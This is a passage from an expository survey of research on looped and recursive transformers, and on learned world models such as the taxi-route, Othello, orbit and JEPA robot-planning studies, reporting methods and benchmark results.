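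Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau introduced the Tiny Recursive Model later that year. It has 7 million parameters and uses a single two-layer block for both roles. Her paper, *Less is More*, won first place in the ARC Prize 2025 paper awards.

Both models learn from correct solutions without worked steps. They are trained with a method called deep supervision, which divides the loops into segments. At the end of each segment, the model gives a full answer, and the training algorithm compares it with the solution and adjusts the parameters. The next segment starts from the state that the previous one reached, so the model practises improving unfinished answers.

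The table shows scores collected by Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026) in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*. They developed Infiloop, the model in the last row. The Sudoku test consists of very hard 9 × 9 puzzles, and the maze test requires finding the shortest path through a 30 × 30 grid. In both tests, an answer counts only if every cell is right.

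| Model | Parameters | Sudoku | Mazes | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 0% | 0% | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Infiloop | 7 million | 97.9% | 87.4% | 49.1% | 13.6% |

The comparison with DeepSeek-R1 is uneven because the small networks are trained separately for each kind of puzzle and can do nothing else, whereas R1 is a general model from January 2025. The best general models now solve nearly all the ARC puzzles.

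The Hierarchical Reasoning Model attracted wide attention when its developers reported a score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1. The ARC Prize Foundation then tested it on hidden puzzles and removed parts of it to see which mattered (*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, 2025). It scored 32% on the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 2% on ARC-AGI-2, according to the summary in *ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis*. *ARC-AGI and Small Models* reports that replacing the model's two-level structure with an ordinary transformer of similar size lowered the score by only about five percentage points. The repeated refinement of the answer mattered much more, especially during training.

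ARC Prize also found that most of the performance came from memorising solutions to the evaluation tasks, and that training on other tasks helped little. *How to Train Your HRM* explains that every ARC task has a new rule, so the model has to train on the solved examples that come with the test tasks. It therefore learns a new rule by changing its parameters, much as the test-time training systems of 2024 did. The loops help the model apply the rule, but they don't let it work out a new one without further training.

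### Keeping a solution once the model has found it

Ren and Liu (2026) found in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model can fail on a Sudoku with a single empty cell. The model is designed on the assumption that a finished answer is a fixed point, meaning a state that another loop leaves unchanged. Ren and Liu attribute the failure to this assumption being violated.

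Li and colleagues found a similar weakness in the Tiny Recursive Model. They took puzzles that this model and Infiloop had both solved within 36 rounds of updates, and ran both models for another 36 rounds. The Tiny Recursive Model lost 19.7% of its solutions, while Infiloop kept all of them.

An ordinary loop replaces the old state with the block's latest output, z(t). Infiloop moves only part of the way towards it:

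h(t) = h(t−1) + γ(t) · (z(t) − h(t−1))

Here γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1. It depends on a learned score for the new output and on the scores of earlier outputs, which count for less as they get older. On average, γ was about 0.40 while a puzzle remained unsolved, jumped to 0.91 in the round that solved it, and then settled at 0.56. The score closely tracks whether the board is correct, even though the network gets no feedback on this during a test. The median score was 7.25 for correct boards and 2.75 for boards with 20 wrong cells.

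Li and colleagues report that Infiloop continues to improve past 20,000 steps, counting every execution of a layer as a step. On a sample of test puzzles, its accuracy was 86.5% after 936 layers, 90.9% after 1,872, 92.4% after 3,744 and 92.7% after 24,960. (The 97.9% in the table comes from a separate evaluation of the complete system.) Training used about 500 layers per puzzle, so the longest run was about 50 times as long as in training. Going from 3,744 to 24,960 layers took almost seven times as much computation but added only 0.3 percentage points, so the result mainly shows that very long runs don't reduce accuracy.

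It is less clear how badly additional layers harm the Tiny Recursive Model. In one experiment, its accuracy fell from 62.2% to 58.1% as the number of layers increased from 468 to 1,872. In another, its accuracy reached 83.7% after 24,960 layers.

Sudoku puzzles are all the same size, so, as in Brösamle and Eckstein's experiments, they test whether a model can run for more steps rather than whether it can handle larger problems. Even at this fixed size, Infiloop solved only about 60% of the puzzles with 60 empty cells when it ran for 1,872 layers.

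### Longer chains of facts

Kohli and colleagues tested whether more loops let a model follow longer chains. They trained models on chains of up to 12 facts about invented entities and asked only for the final answer. The models failed on longer chains when they ran the same number of loops as in training. With extra loops, a model trained with six loops could follow chains of up to 14 facts, and one trained with eight could follow up to 19.

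The course of training suggests that the models had found a reusable rule. One model needed more than 1.3 million updates to master chains of four facts, but very few more to master chains of 19.

Running too many loops, however, led to overthinking. At every chain length, the model's preference for the right answer over its closest competitor rose with each loop until it peaked, then declined. Longer chains had lower peaks, so adding loops could not compensate for the extra length. Varying the number of loops at random during training slowed the decline but did not stop it.

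Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, examined how a looped transformer follows a chain. One of their models uses the update rule h(t+1) = B(h(t) + e) with a block of three layers, and runs one loop for each token of input. Consider an invented chain that starts with "Ana", continues with the relations "mother", "employer" and "city", and ends with an equals sign:

1. In the first loop, attention at the equals sign picks out "mother", and the state there comes to represent Ana's mother.
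2. In the second loop, attention moves to "employer", and the state becomes the mother's employer.
3. In the third loop, attention moves to "city", and the state becomes the employer's city, which is the answer.

Liang and colleagues read the intermediate answers by applying the model's output layer to the state after each loop. These answers were always correct, even on inputs of 15 tokens, although the training inputs had at most 12. The researchers also replaced the state at the equals sign with the state from another chain. The model then usually applied its next relation to the other chain's entity, so it was using the state in its computation.

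The model also has to track its place in the list of relations. It does this with a marker in each relation's internal state, which changes after the model uses that relation. When the researchers made the 14th relation look used, the model skipped it, and accuracy at that step fell to 9.4%. A correction calculated from earlier positions restored the marker and brought accuracy back to 93.8%. The model was therefore using the same marker at positions beyond its training length.

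Both parts of this mechanism deteriorate on long chains. The marker stays strong up to about the 15th relation, then falls to a third of its strength by the 23rd. The state at the equals sign becomes unreliable. On inputs of 30 tokens, the model got only 5.5% of steps 12 to 19 right. When Liang and colleagues supplied the corresponding state from a 20-token version of the same chain, accuracy on these steps rose to 83.6%.

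Each loop overwrites the previous entity, so the model can't return to an earlier result after a mistake. Errors therefore compound as they do in written reasoning, and the risk at each step grows with the length of the chain. A second model stored its intermediate results at different positions along the chain, but after a few more loops it could hardly use them for the next step, even though the researchers could still read the right entity from the state 96.9% of the time.

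### Fixed points and the original question

If the right answer is a fixed point that attracts nearby states, extra loops cannot spoil it. Suppose the state is a single number, and each loop adds the input e to it and halves the result. With e = 8 and a starting state of 0, the states are 4, 6, 7, 7.5 and so on, approaching 8. The number 8 is a fixed point because half of 8 + 8 is 8, and each loop halves any error. The fixed point always equals e, so a different input leads to a different answer.

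Now suppose the input is used only as the starting state, and each loop halves the state without adding e. A starting state of 8 becomes 4, then 2, then 1, and so on, approaching 0. Every other starting state also approaches 0, so repeated looping gradually erases the information about the question.

Labovich proved more generally that without re-injecting the input, almost every choice of parameters gives a network whose fixed points are isolated and do not depend on the input. The input can only determine which of these points the network reaches, and it is hard to train the network to reach the right one. Re-injection lets the fixed points vary with the input, and rescaling the state after every loop makes them easier to keep stable. Labovich trained small looped transformers to compute running totals on strings of 32 bits and tested them on 512 bits. The models without re-injection got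 none right in any configuration.

Re-injection does not prevent every failure. It did not eliminate overthinking in Kohli and colleagues' experiments, and the model that Liang and colleagues traced also overthought. Fixed points are also the wrong goal for a procedure whose state must keep changing.

In *LSTM-UT*, Kavuncu and Hafez (2026) studied one such procedure, Rule 30, which updates a row of black and white cells. Each cell's new colour depends on its old colour and those of its two neighbours. One wrong cell soon affects many others. They used rows of 64 cells and trained models so that each loop advanced the row by one step.

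The plain looped models trained on up to 12 steps became unreliable somewhere between steps 18 and 31, and re-injection did not help. When each loop multiplied the old state by 0.9 before adding the block's changes, 99.6% of rows were still entirely correct at step 60. With this decay, small errors faded while the block's changes kept updating the row. Kavuncu and Hafez trained 30 models with forms of decay that worked reliably, and 29 of them still had more than half of their rows entirely correct after 1,000 steps.

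This is strong evidence that a transformer can learn a step and repeat it far beyond its training length. But the row had a fixed size, and these models had fewer than 100,000 parameters.

### When to stop

Geiping and colleagues' stopping rule ends the loop when one more pass hardly changes the model's prediction. Kohli and colleagues found that this rule often stopped their models too early, because a prediction can remain steady while the probability is still spread over many answers. They got better results by also requiring the model to assign most of the probability to a few answers.

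A network can also learn when to stop looping. Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, added a small component that chooses the number of loops, and used reinforcement learning to train it to make choices that lead to accurate predictions. They trained models on binary sums with fewer than 20 digits and tested them on sums with up to 60.

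Without this component, models that were equally good at short sums differed widely on long ones, as earlier researchers had found with position encodings. Varying the number of loops at random during training made the models more consistent. When Kuo and colleagues scored each model at its best number of loops, learned stopping gave the highest accuracy on three of four tasks, including addition. But it sometimes led a model to consistently learn a method that failed on longer inputs.

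Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, proved how many loops are safe in a simplified case. The task is to decide which points in a network of lines are connected, directly or through other points. Each loop triples the number of steps over which information has spread, so t loops cover 3ᵗ steps. But if the training loops are too few to finish spreading information through the training examples, the model learns a bias. It gradually weakens the part of the state that distinguishes connected points from unconnected ones. After t loops, the bias has reduced this part to

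γ^((3ᵗ − 1)/2)

of its unbiased strength, where γ is slightly below 1. If γ is 0.999, for example, 99% remains after three loops, 69% after six and only 4% after eight. Too few loops therefore miss real connections, and too many create false ones.

In one experiment, a model trained with three loops on lines of four points handled lines of 16 points perfectly with six loops, but failed with fewer or more loops. The theorem guarantees correct answers within a range of loop counts that depends on the training examples, the number of training loops and the test problem. Training with more loops widens the range. The proof covers a transformer without the usual feed-forward layers or standard attention, so it does not give a safe number of loops for a language model.

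### Looped language models at scale

Looping a language model's layers is worthwhile only if it helps more than other uses of the same computation. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports that a model with four loops takes about four times as much computation per training token as an ordinary model with the same number of parameters. That computation could instead go toward training a larger ordinary model or training on more data.

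Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured this trade-off in 116 training runs. They compared models that executed the same number of layers, some with repeated layers and others with all layers different. A model's ability to predict text depended on an effective number of parameters

N_once + r^0.46 · N_loop

where N_once is the number of parameters outside the loop, N_loop the number inside it, and r the number of loops. Since 4^0.46 is about 1.9, running a block four times was worth about 1.9 separate blocks, although it cost as much to run as four. A model with 410 million parameters and four loops predicted text as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but its training cost as much as that of an ordinary model with a billion.

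Looped models do better on reasoning than their text prediction suggests. Le and colleagues describe an experiment by Nikunj Saunshi and colleagues that compared a looped model, with 12 layers run twice, to an ordinary model with 24 different layers, both trained on the same 250 billion tokens. The looped model predicted text less well but scored 34.3% on mathematical word problems, against 29.3% for the ordinary one. Too much repetition removed the advantage, and a model with four layers run six times scored 4.5 points below the ordinary one.

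Where memory is scarce, as on a phone, saving parameters can matter more than saving computation. Le and colleagues cite a 125-million-parameter model with 30 layers. On an iPhone 13, running each layer twice increased its running time only from 15.6 to 16.0 milliseconds, while a model with 60 different layers took 29.0. Repeating the layers raised average accuracy on common-sense questions slightly, from 46.3% to 47.0%.

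Ouro, one of the largest looped model families, has up to 2.6 billion parameters, uses four loops and trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. According to *Looped World Models*, it performs as well as ordinary models two to three times its size. But *There Is No Free Loop* (2026) finds that such models benefit from additional loops only within the range they trained on. *Parcae* (2026) likewise reports that the gains from extra loops at test time level off predictably. Neither result shows the kind of extrapolation needed to compute the thousandth step of Rule 30.

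Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, present the best evidence so far for looping at scale. Their model Loopie has 20 billion parameters in 27 layers and runs each layer twice before moving to the next. They compared it with an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model that took the same time to train. Loopie overtook the larger model after about 600 billion tokens and stayed ahead until the comparison ended at 800 billion.

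The comparison matched training time, but the researchers estimate that Loopie did about 42% more arithmetic. It could do this in the same time because it stored fewer layers, which freed memory for larger batches. Gao and colleagues used only two loops because the benefit of each additional loop fell quickly. *Truncate or Not?* (2026) also ranks two loops first among looped settings. It finds that two-loop models nearly match the best ordinary models for a given amount of computation, with substantially fewer parameters.

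At this scale, looping saves parameters and may improve reasoning, but it does not provide unbounded computation. Loopie runs each token through its 27 layers twice, for 54 layers of computation, so the limits of networks with a fixed number of layers still apply. For longer reasoning it writes a chain of thought, as other models do, and during reinforcement learning its answers could be up to 64,000 tokens long.

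### Hidden and written reasoning

Unlike written reasoning, hidden loops take up no room in the context window. They also let training process all the tokens of a text in parallel, whereas a model has to produce written reasoning one token at a time. In a comparison on programming problems that Le and colleagues cite, a model that reasoned partly in hidden loops took 11.5 seconds, while a model with written reasoning took 15.2. However, the model with hidden loops needed nearly twice as much memory, and the two models' answers may have differed in length and quality.

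Written reasoning gives a model more storage than looping does, because every token adds to what the model can look up later, whereas another loop only rewrites a state of fixed size. Saunshi and colleagues proved that a looped transformer can reproduce any given number of written steps with the same number of loops. But Le and colleagues point out that the construction in this proof also gives the model an extra token position for every step, so loops alone do not replace the storage that written tokens provide.

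Writing out intermediate steps may also make long procedures more stable. Written digits are discrete, so small numerical errors in the internal state disappear once the model writes the right digit. In a looped network, these errors pass into the next step unless something like Kavuncu and Hafez's decay removes them.

People can also read a chain of thought directly, but to read hidden reasoning they need tools that translate internal states into words or numbers. Liang and colleagues' tools worked well for the chain of relations but less well for some arithmetic tasks. In one, each step multiplies a number by a given integer, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. Some models gave correct final answers on inputs longer than those in training, even though the researchers could barely detect the earlier intermediate numbers.

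The model may not need these numbers. If a step multiplies by 10, the result depends only on the previous number's remainder after division by 5, so 3, 8 and 13 all lead to 31. A model can treat these three numbers as the same and still answer correctly. A right answer on a long problem therefore does not show that a looped model followed the intended steps.

Written reasoning can also contain wrong intermediate steps when the final answer is right. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments with shifted letters, one model wrote the wrong intermediate string every time and still gave the right answer. A simple program could detect that mistake by comparing two strings. To make the same check on a looped model, researchers must first find out where it stores its intermediate results and how to read them.

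## Models trained to predict their environment

Liang and colleagues' looped models sometimes gave the right number without representing the intended steps. Similarly, any system that learns by prediction may predict its environment very well without learning how the environment works. This applies to both language models and the "world models" that some researchers want to build instead.

### What counts as a world model

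A world model, in Zahavy's broad sense, predicts what will happen after an action. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed as early as 1943 that the mind carries a small model of reality and of its own possible actions. Mitchell (2023) sets a high standard for such models in *AI's challenge of understanding the world*, writing that people's mental models reflect the causes of events rather than correlations, and that people use them to plan in unfamiliar situations and to imagine what would have happened if they had acted differently.

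By 2026 companies were using the term "world model" for robot planners, video generators and game simulators. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, complains in a Chinese article, *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), that the term has come to stand for everything current AI lacks. Yann LeCun, the best-known advocate of world models, partly agrees. He says in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) that the term is becoming a "buzzword", and that he uses it to mean something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions".

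Studies of language models often use the term more narrowly, for an internal record of the situation that a text describes, such as the position in a board game. Researchers can test for such a record more easily because they know the true situation.

### Taxi rides through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned taxi rides in Manhattan into text. Each ride is written as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, such as N, NE and SW. They trained transformers from scratch to predict the next direction. Some models were trained on shortest routes and others on 91 million random walks through the streets, but none were given a map.

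The models appeared to have learned the city's street layout. The next turn they predicted as most likely was legal almost every time, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of intersections.

Legal moves can be weak evidence that a model tracks the state of a game. In a version of Connect Four where each of the seven columns holds 1,000 discs and play continues until the board is full, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the game would choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

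Vafa and colleagues therefore used a stricter test. When two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are legal after both, and the test checked whether a model treated them that way. A model with a perfect map would score 100%. The random-walk model scored 50% and the shortest-route model 10%. Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and flyovers that do not exist. When the researchers inserted random errors into correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan, so occasional errors could not explain the false streets and flyovers.

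In the last test, the software sometimes replaced the model's turn with the legal turn the model ranked lowest, but always left a way to reach the destination. The table shows the share of rides that were still valid.

| Chance of a forced turn at each step | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 66% | 100% |
| 10% | 6% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 93% |
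| 75% | 0% | 51% |

Shortest routes never contain a wrong turn, so the first model had no practice at recovering from one. Random walks contain plenty of them.

### A good map, read unreliably

The random-walk model had a better map than its routes suggested. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a distinct pattern in its internal activity for each intersection. For 99.6% of intersections, they could use this pattern to detect the taxi's presence at least 90% of the time.

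To find out whether the model used its internal patterns for the taxi's location, the researchers replaced the pattern for the true location with the pattern for another intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the model then chose the turn that led from the new intersection to the destination. It never chose that turn without the edit, and did so in only 8% of trials when the researchers inserted the pattern for a random intersection. Another part of the internal activity indicated the direction of the destination. Without it, the model still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

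Beckmann and colleagues attribute the illegal turns to overlap between the patterns. More than 4,500 of them share a small part of the model's internal state. When a taxi has already driven a long way and is still far from its destination, which almost never happens in training, the pattern for its true location weakens and a similar one can replace it. The model then outputs a turn that is legal at the location the similar pattern represents. Tong and colleagues' route planners may have failed on long routes for a related reason.

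As a check, Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct pattern after every move. This raised the share of successful rides with frequent forced turns from 63% to 72%, so losing track of position explains some of the failures but not most of them. The original criticism still applies to the models trained on shortest and nearly shortest routes, for which they could reliably recognise only 13% and 17% of the intersections.

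In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained transformers on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. The researchers could read the position of the discs from the models' internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the models' predicted moves changed to fit it. Adam Karvonen later found similar representations in a model trained on chess games.

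The training games also matter. Vafa and colleagues tested two of the Othello models by forcing some of their moves. The model trained on artificially generated games continued almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. Simpler tests had shown no difference between the two models.

Even a useful internal board may leave out details the model doesn't need to predict the next move. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), models that had learned to predict Othello moves were trained further to write out the whole board. The boards often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the right set of legal moves. The taxi model likewise has similar internal patterns for intersections with the same legal turns. Confusing two such intersections is harmless at first, but the taxi may later reach a corner where the difference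 matters.

Othello is also an easy case for a model of text. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* points out that people can play a full game with pen and paper, but cannot do a physical task such as sweeping a floor that way.

### Orbits and the law of gravity

Planetary motion is a harder test, because an accurate forecast does not require the law behind it. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Isaac Newton explained them. According to Newton, the force between a planet and the sun is

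F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to problems that ellipses cannot solve.

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of simulated planetary positions. On new solar systems its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how much of the variation in the true values the predictions account for, and 1 is a perfect score.)

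They then fine-tuned the model to predict forces. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so nobody could calculate the force from the positions alone. To allow for this, the researchers supplied two correct force values from every test system, after which only the distance varied. The predictions were still poor. A program that searched for a formula to describe them found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was

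F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁))

which does not depend on distance at all. When a simple statistical method received the true masses, positions and velocities instead, the same search found Newton's law every time.

The strange formulas may reflect the search method rather than laws the model had learned, because a search that can combine sines and cosines will fit a strange formula to almost any poor predictions. The experiment still shows that learning to predict orbits had not prepared the model to learn about forces.

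Vafa and colleagues also gave a small version of the test to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had surely been trained on text about Newton's law. Each prompt contained 450 positions of a planet and ten force values, which were not labelled as forces. Most predictions were poor, but the models had to write out all 450 values, so some of the errors may come from the long calculation rather than from failing to recognise the law.

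In a February 2026 reply, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced part of the failure to how the orbit model's data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token, so at the start of training the model represented neighbouring intervals no more similarly than distant ones. The trained model had learned only a rough map of space, and it could not have calculated the force without accurate distances.

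Liu and colleagues gave small transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers. At first, small errors accumulated until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training made the predictions much more stable. But models given 100 earlier positions learned to fit ellipses rather than compute forces.

The researchers then let the model see only two positions. Newton's law makes this enough, because for a short time step d the next position is approximately

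r(t + d) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − d) + a(t) · d²

where r(t) is the planet's position at time t and a(t) is its acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, so the only thing left to learn is the acceleration. With two positions, the researchers could read the force from the model's internal activity with an R² of about 0.999. With 100 positions, this fell to about 0.9, while R² for the shape of the ellipse was 0.998.

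Transformers can therefore learn the force if the setup favours it, but the people who chose this setup already knew Newton's law. All the orbits also had the same sun, so the model never had to learn how the force depends on mass. Liu and colleagues suspect that the Newtonian version would predict better in truly unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this. On ordinary orbits, the models that had learned ellipses predicted more accurately.

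### LeCun's case for abstract prediction

LeCun proposes that models predict abstract representations of their input rather than the input itself. Text suits prediction because its vocabulary is finite, but a video consists of millions of continuous values, many of which depend on things nobody can predict, such as the movement of leaves in the wind. AMI Labs, which LeCun founded after leaving Meta in 2025, argues in *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026) that generative methods therefore work poorly on data from cameras and other sensors. Its own models are supposed to learn abstract representations, "ignoring unpredictable details". People seem to do something similar when they see a glass fall and expect it to break, without predicting where each splinter will land.

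His other main argument, separate from his claim that errors compound in long texts, concerns planning. A system that can predict the results of actions can consider actions nobody has demonstrated, compare their results with a goal and choose the best, whereas a system that imitates good actions depends on examples of what to do in each situation. The goal can also be new, because the system uses it only to compare results. Objects in an unfamiliar kitchen obey the same physics as those in the laboratory, so a model that has learned the physics should be able to plan there without further training.

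LeCun described a complete design in 2022. A perception module estimates the state of the world, an actor proposes actions, a world model predicts their results, and a cost module scores them. A short-term memory stores states, and a configurator adjusts the other parts to the task. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) repeats a criticism that the configurator is underspecified. It adds that the design has no lasting store of facts outside the model's parameters, so correcting a fact requires retraining.

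### How a joint-embedding predictive architecture works

The core of the design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an input. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, describe a version for robots from Meta, which works as follows:

1. An encoder turns each camera image into an embedding, z(t). It divides the image into squares of 16 × 16 pixels and describes each square with 1,664 numbers.
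2. A predictor receives recent embeddings, the positions of the robot's joints or gripper, and the robot's actions. It predicts the next embedding, ẑ(t+1).
3. The encoder processes the image that the camera actually recorded next, which gives z(t+1).
4. The training algorithm adjusts the predictor to reduce the loss, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the numbers in ẑ(t+1) and z(t+1).

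The predictor never has to reproduce an image. But if the encoder is trained at the same time, it can give every image the same embedding, such as a list of zeros. The predictor can then always output zeros, and the loss is zero although the system has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which LeCun co-wrote, describes existing JEPA methods as highly prone to it. LeWorldModel prevents collapse with a second term in the loss, which penalises embeddings that are not spread out. In RoboJEPA the encoder is already trained and fixed, so the predictor cannot cause a collapse.

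To plan, a person gives the system a picture of the desired result, which the encoder turns into a goal embedding, z(goal). The system then looks for the sequence of H actions that makes

|ẑ(t+H) − z(goal)|

as small as possible. It tries many random sequences, predicts where each one leads, keeps the best and tries new sequences similar to them. As the robot moves, the system takes in new images and plans again.

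Predictions about distant steps depend on earlier predictions, so errors can compound as they do in a chain of thought. Zholus and colleagues therefore also train the predictor on its own earlier outputs. New images help even more, because they replace the predicted state with the real one. This correction is available only when the problem is in the camera's view, so a system that has to add two long numbers in its internal state doesn't get it.

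Predicting embeddings does not solve the problem of uncertainty either. If a car may turn left or right at a junction, an encoder should preserve this important difference. But a predictor with a single output can only predict one of the turns or something in between. *VJEPA* (2026) points out that existing planners that predict embeddings all use single-output predictors, and proposes a predictor that represents several possible futures.

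### What the robots have done

In June 2025, Meta released V-JEPA 2, the most complete public demonstration of the idea. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, describes the model's encoder, which has 1.2 billion parameters and learned from more than a million hours of internet video. The model was trained to predict the embeddings of hidden parts of each video. Researchers then trained a predictor on the effects of actions, using only 62 hours of robot recordings.

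V-JEPA 2-AC could control robot arms in places where nobody had collected training data, without rewards or practice on the specific task. However, *V-JEPA 2* (2025) notes that people supplied the subgoals, so the system did not have to divide the tasks into stages itself. V-JEPA 2-AC took about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with about four minutes for a planner that generated pixels. LeWorldModel, with just 15 million parameters, reduced planning time further and could plan up to 48 times faster than systems based on large pretrained models.

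RoboJEPA, from October 2026, has up to 8 billion parameters and learned from 15,022 hours of video of 12 types of robot. Its prediction error fell steadily and predictably with more training computation, and larger models tended to be better at grasping, lifting and placing objects in real-world tests. Models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after picking up an object, while smaller ones often dropped it. The test recordings, which Zholus and colleagues call out of distribution, came from two collections that also supplied training data, so they probably differed only mildly from what the models had seen.

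Other tests from late 2026 were much harder for V-JEPA 2-AC. In *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026), researchers fine-tuned it on 180 demonstrations and tested it on six tasks with a real robot arm. It succeeded in 24 of 120 trials. When a cup blocked a drawer, it opened the drawer in only 3 of 20 trials, probably because moving the cup aside does not immediately make the scene look more like the goal picture.

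The researchers' own system adds a second model, which learns from practice what the robot can achieve. This system moved the cup first and succeeded in 12 of 20 trials. Over all six tasks it succeeded in 64 of 120 trials, compared with 26 without the practice, so nearly all of the improvement came from experience on the robot.

How a model represents a scene also affects its performance. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) represents a scene as separate objects instead of a grid of squares. Its success rate on a set of robot-arm tasks was 86.1%, against 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1, a successor to V-JEPA 2. For placing objects, the success rates were 76.7% and zero. Both systems predict embeddings, so predicting embeddings is not enough to give a model a useful description of the world.

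AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026), but it has published less evidence than that funding might suggest. In September it was still in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. French Tech Journal reports that the company's robot planner picked up and placed objects 70% of the time without additional training data. FutureSearch notes that an October robot-planning result from researchers connected with AMI Labs used AMI Labs' own benchmark.

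### Playable worlds and practice in imagination

Other developers do try to predict what the camera will see. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates a scene from a description, such as a snowy mountain at dusk, and lets a user walk around in it for a few minutes and make it rain. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduces a model that generates up to a minute of video and can reconstruct real places in three dimensions. Such systems generate one plausible future, so they do not have to average over all possible futures. They still use computation on details that a planner may not need.

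Genie 3 simulates an environment but does not decide what to do in it. Dreamer 4, which DeepMind presented in September 2025, combines a learned simulator with an agent. The simulator first learned to predict how the computer game Minecraft responds to actions by training on recordings of people playing it. The agent then practised inside the simulator, trying out actions and improving its choices based on the predicted results. It learned to mine diamonds, which takes thousands of actions, in game worlds that differ every time.

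This is generalisation to new landscapes, but the rules of Minecraft are the same as in the training videos of people playing. An agent that practises inside a model can also learn to exploit the model's mistakes, because an action that works only in the simulation earns the same reward there as one that works in the game.

Danijar Hafner, who led the Dreamer 4 project, doubts that a model should compress reality as much as LeCun proposes. He explains in 蒋's article that Dreamer 4 learns to reproduce pixels but makes its predictions in an abstract space. Learning to reproduce an image forces the representation to keep small details, such as an object that may become important later. Randall Balestriero, who has worked with LeCun on JEPA models, says the biggest unknown is how to tell whether the abstract information is useful.

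### Comparisons under the same shift

To test whether abstract prediction generalises better, researchers would have to train two models on the same data, change only what they predict, and give them the same unfamiliar tasks. In the nearest example, a further experiment with taxi routes, Beckmann and colleagues compared two transformers of the same size trained on random walks. One predicted only the next direction, while the other also learned to predict its own next internal state.

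| Test | Next direction only | Next internal state as well |
|---|---|---|
| Street connections read correctly from internal activity | 81.9% | 94.8% |
| Routes to distant destinations without an illegal turn | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| Rides completed despite frequent forced turns | 77.5% | 78.5% |

The additional objective gave the model a clearly better map but hardly improved its driving. The choice of training routes had a far larger effect. Among larger models with the same design, the one trained on random walks completed 63.1% of rides with forced turns, compared with 0.2% for the one trained on nearly shortest routes. The random-walk model also had about three times as many training routes, but the size of the gap suggests that variety was the main reason.

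The robot results do not settle the question for physical tasks. The comparison between V-JEPA 2-AC and a pixel-generating planner concerns speed, and the more recent comparisons are mostly between different JEPA systems. FutureSearch says the October robot planner was compared with general models that turn images and instructions directly into actions, not with leading language models. A fair comparison with a chatbot is difficult because the two kinds of system receive different data and perform different tasks.

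The two approaches are also becoming harder to separate. GPT-6 Astra, which wrote symbolic rules for unfamiliar games and used them to plan its moves, had a world model by LeCun's definition. According to French Tech Journal, LeCun and Gary Marcus have since said that their criticism concerned a "pure LLM". People could check Astra's rules one at a time, but games on a small grid are easy to describe in symbols. A JEPA can handle scenes that would be tedious to describe, such as a cluttered table, but nobody can read its embeddings directly.

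Long tasks remain difficult for learned world models as well. Hafner says the main missing ability is temporal abstraction, which means predicting the outcome of a whole stage of a task without simulating every fraction of a second. LeCun's 2022 proposal includes a hierarchy of JEPAs for this, in which higher levels predict further ahead in less detail. A hierarchy shortens the chain of predictions, but each level can still leave out something a later step needs.
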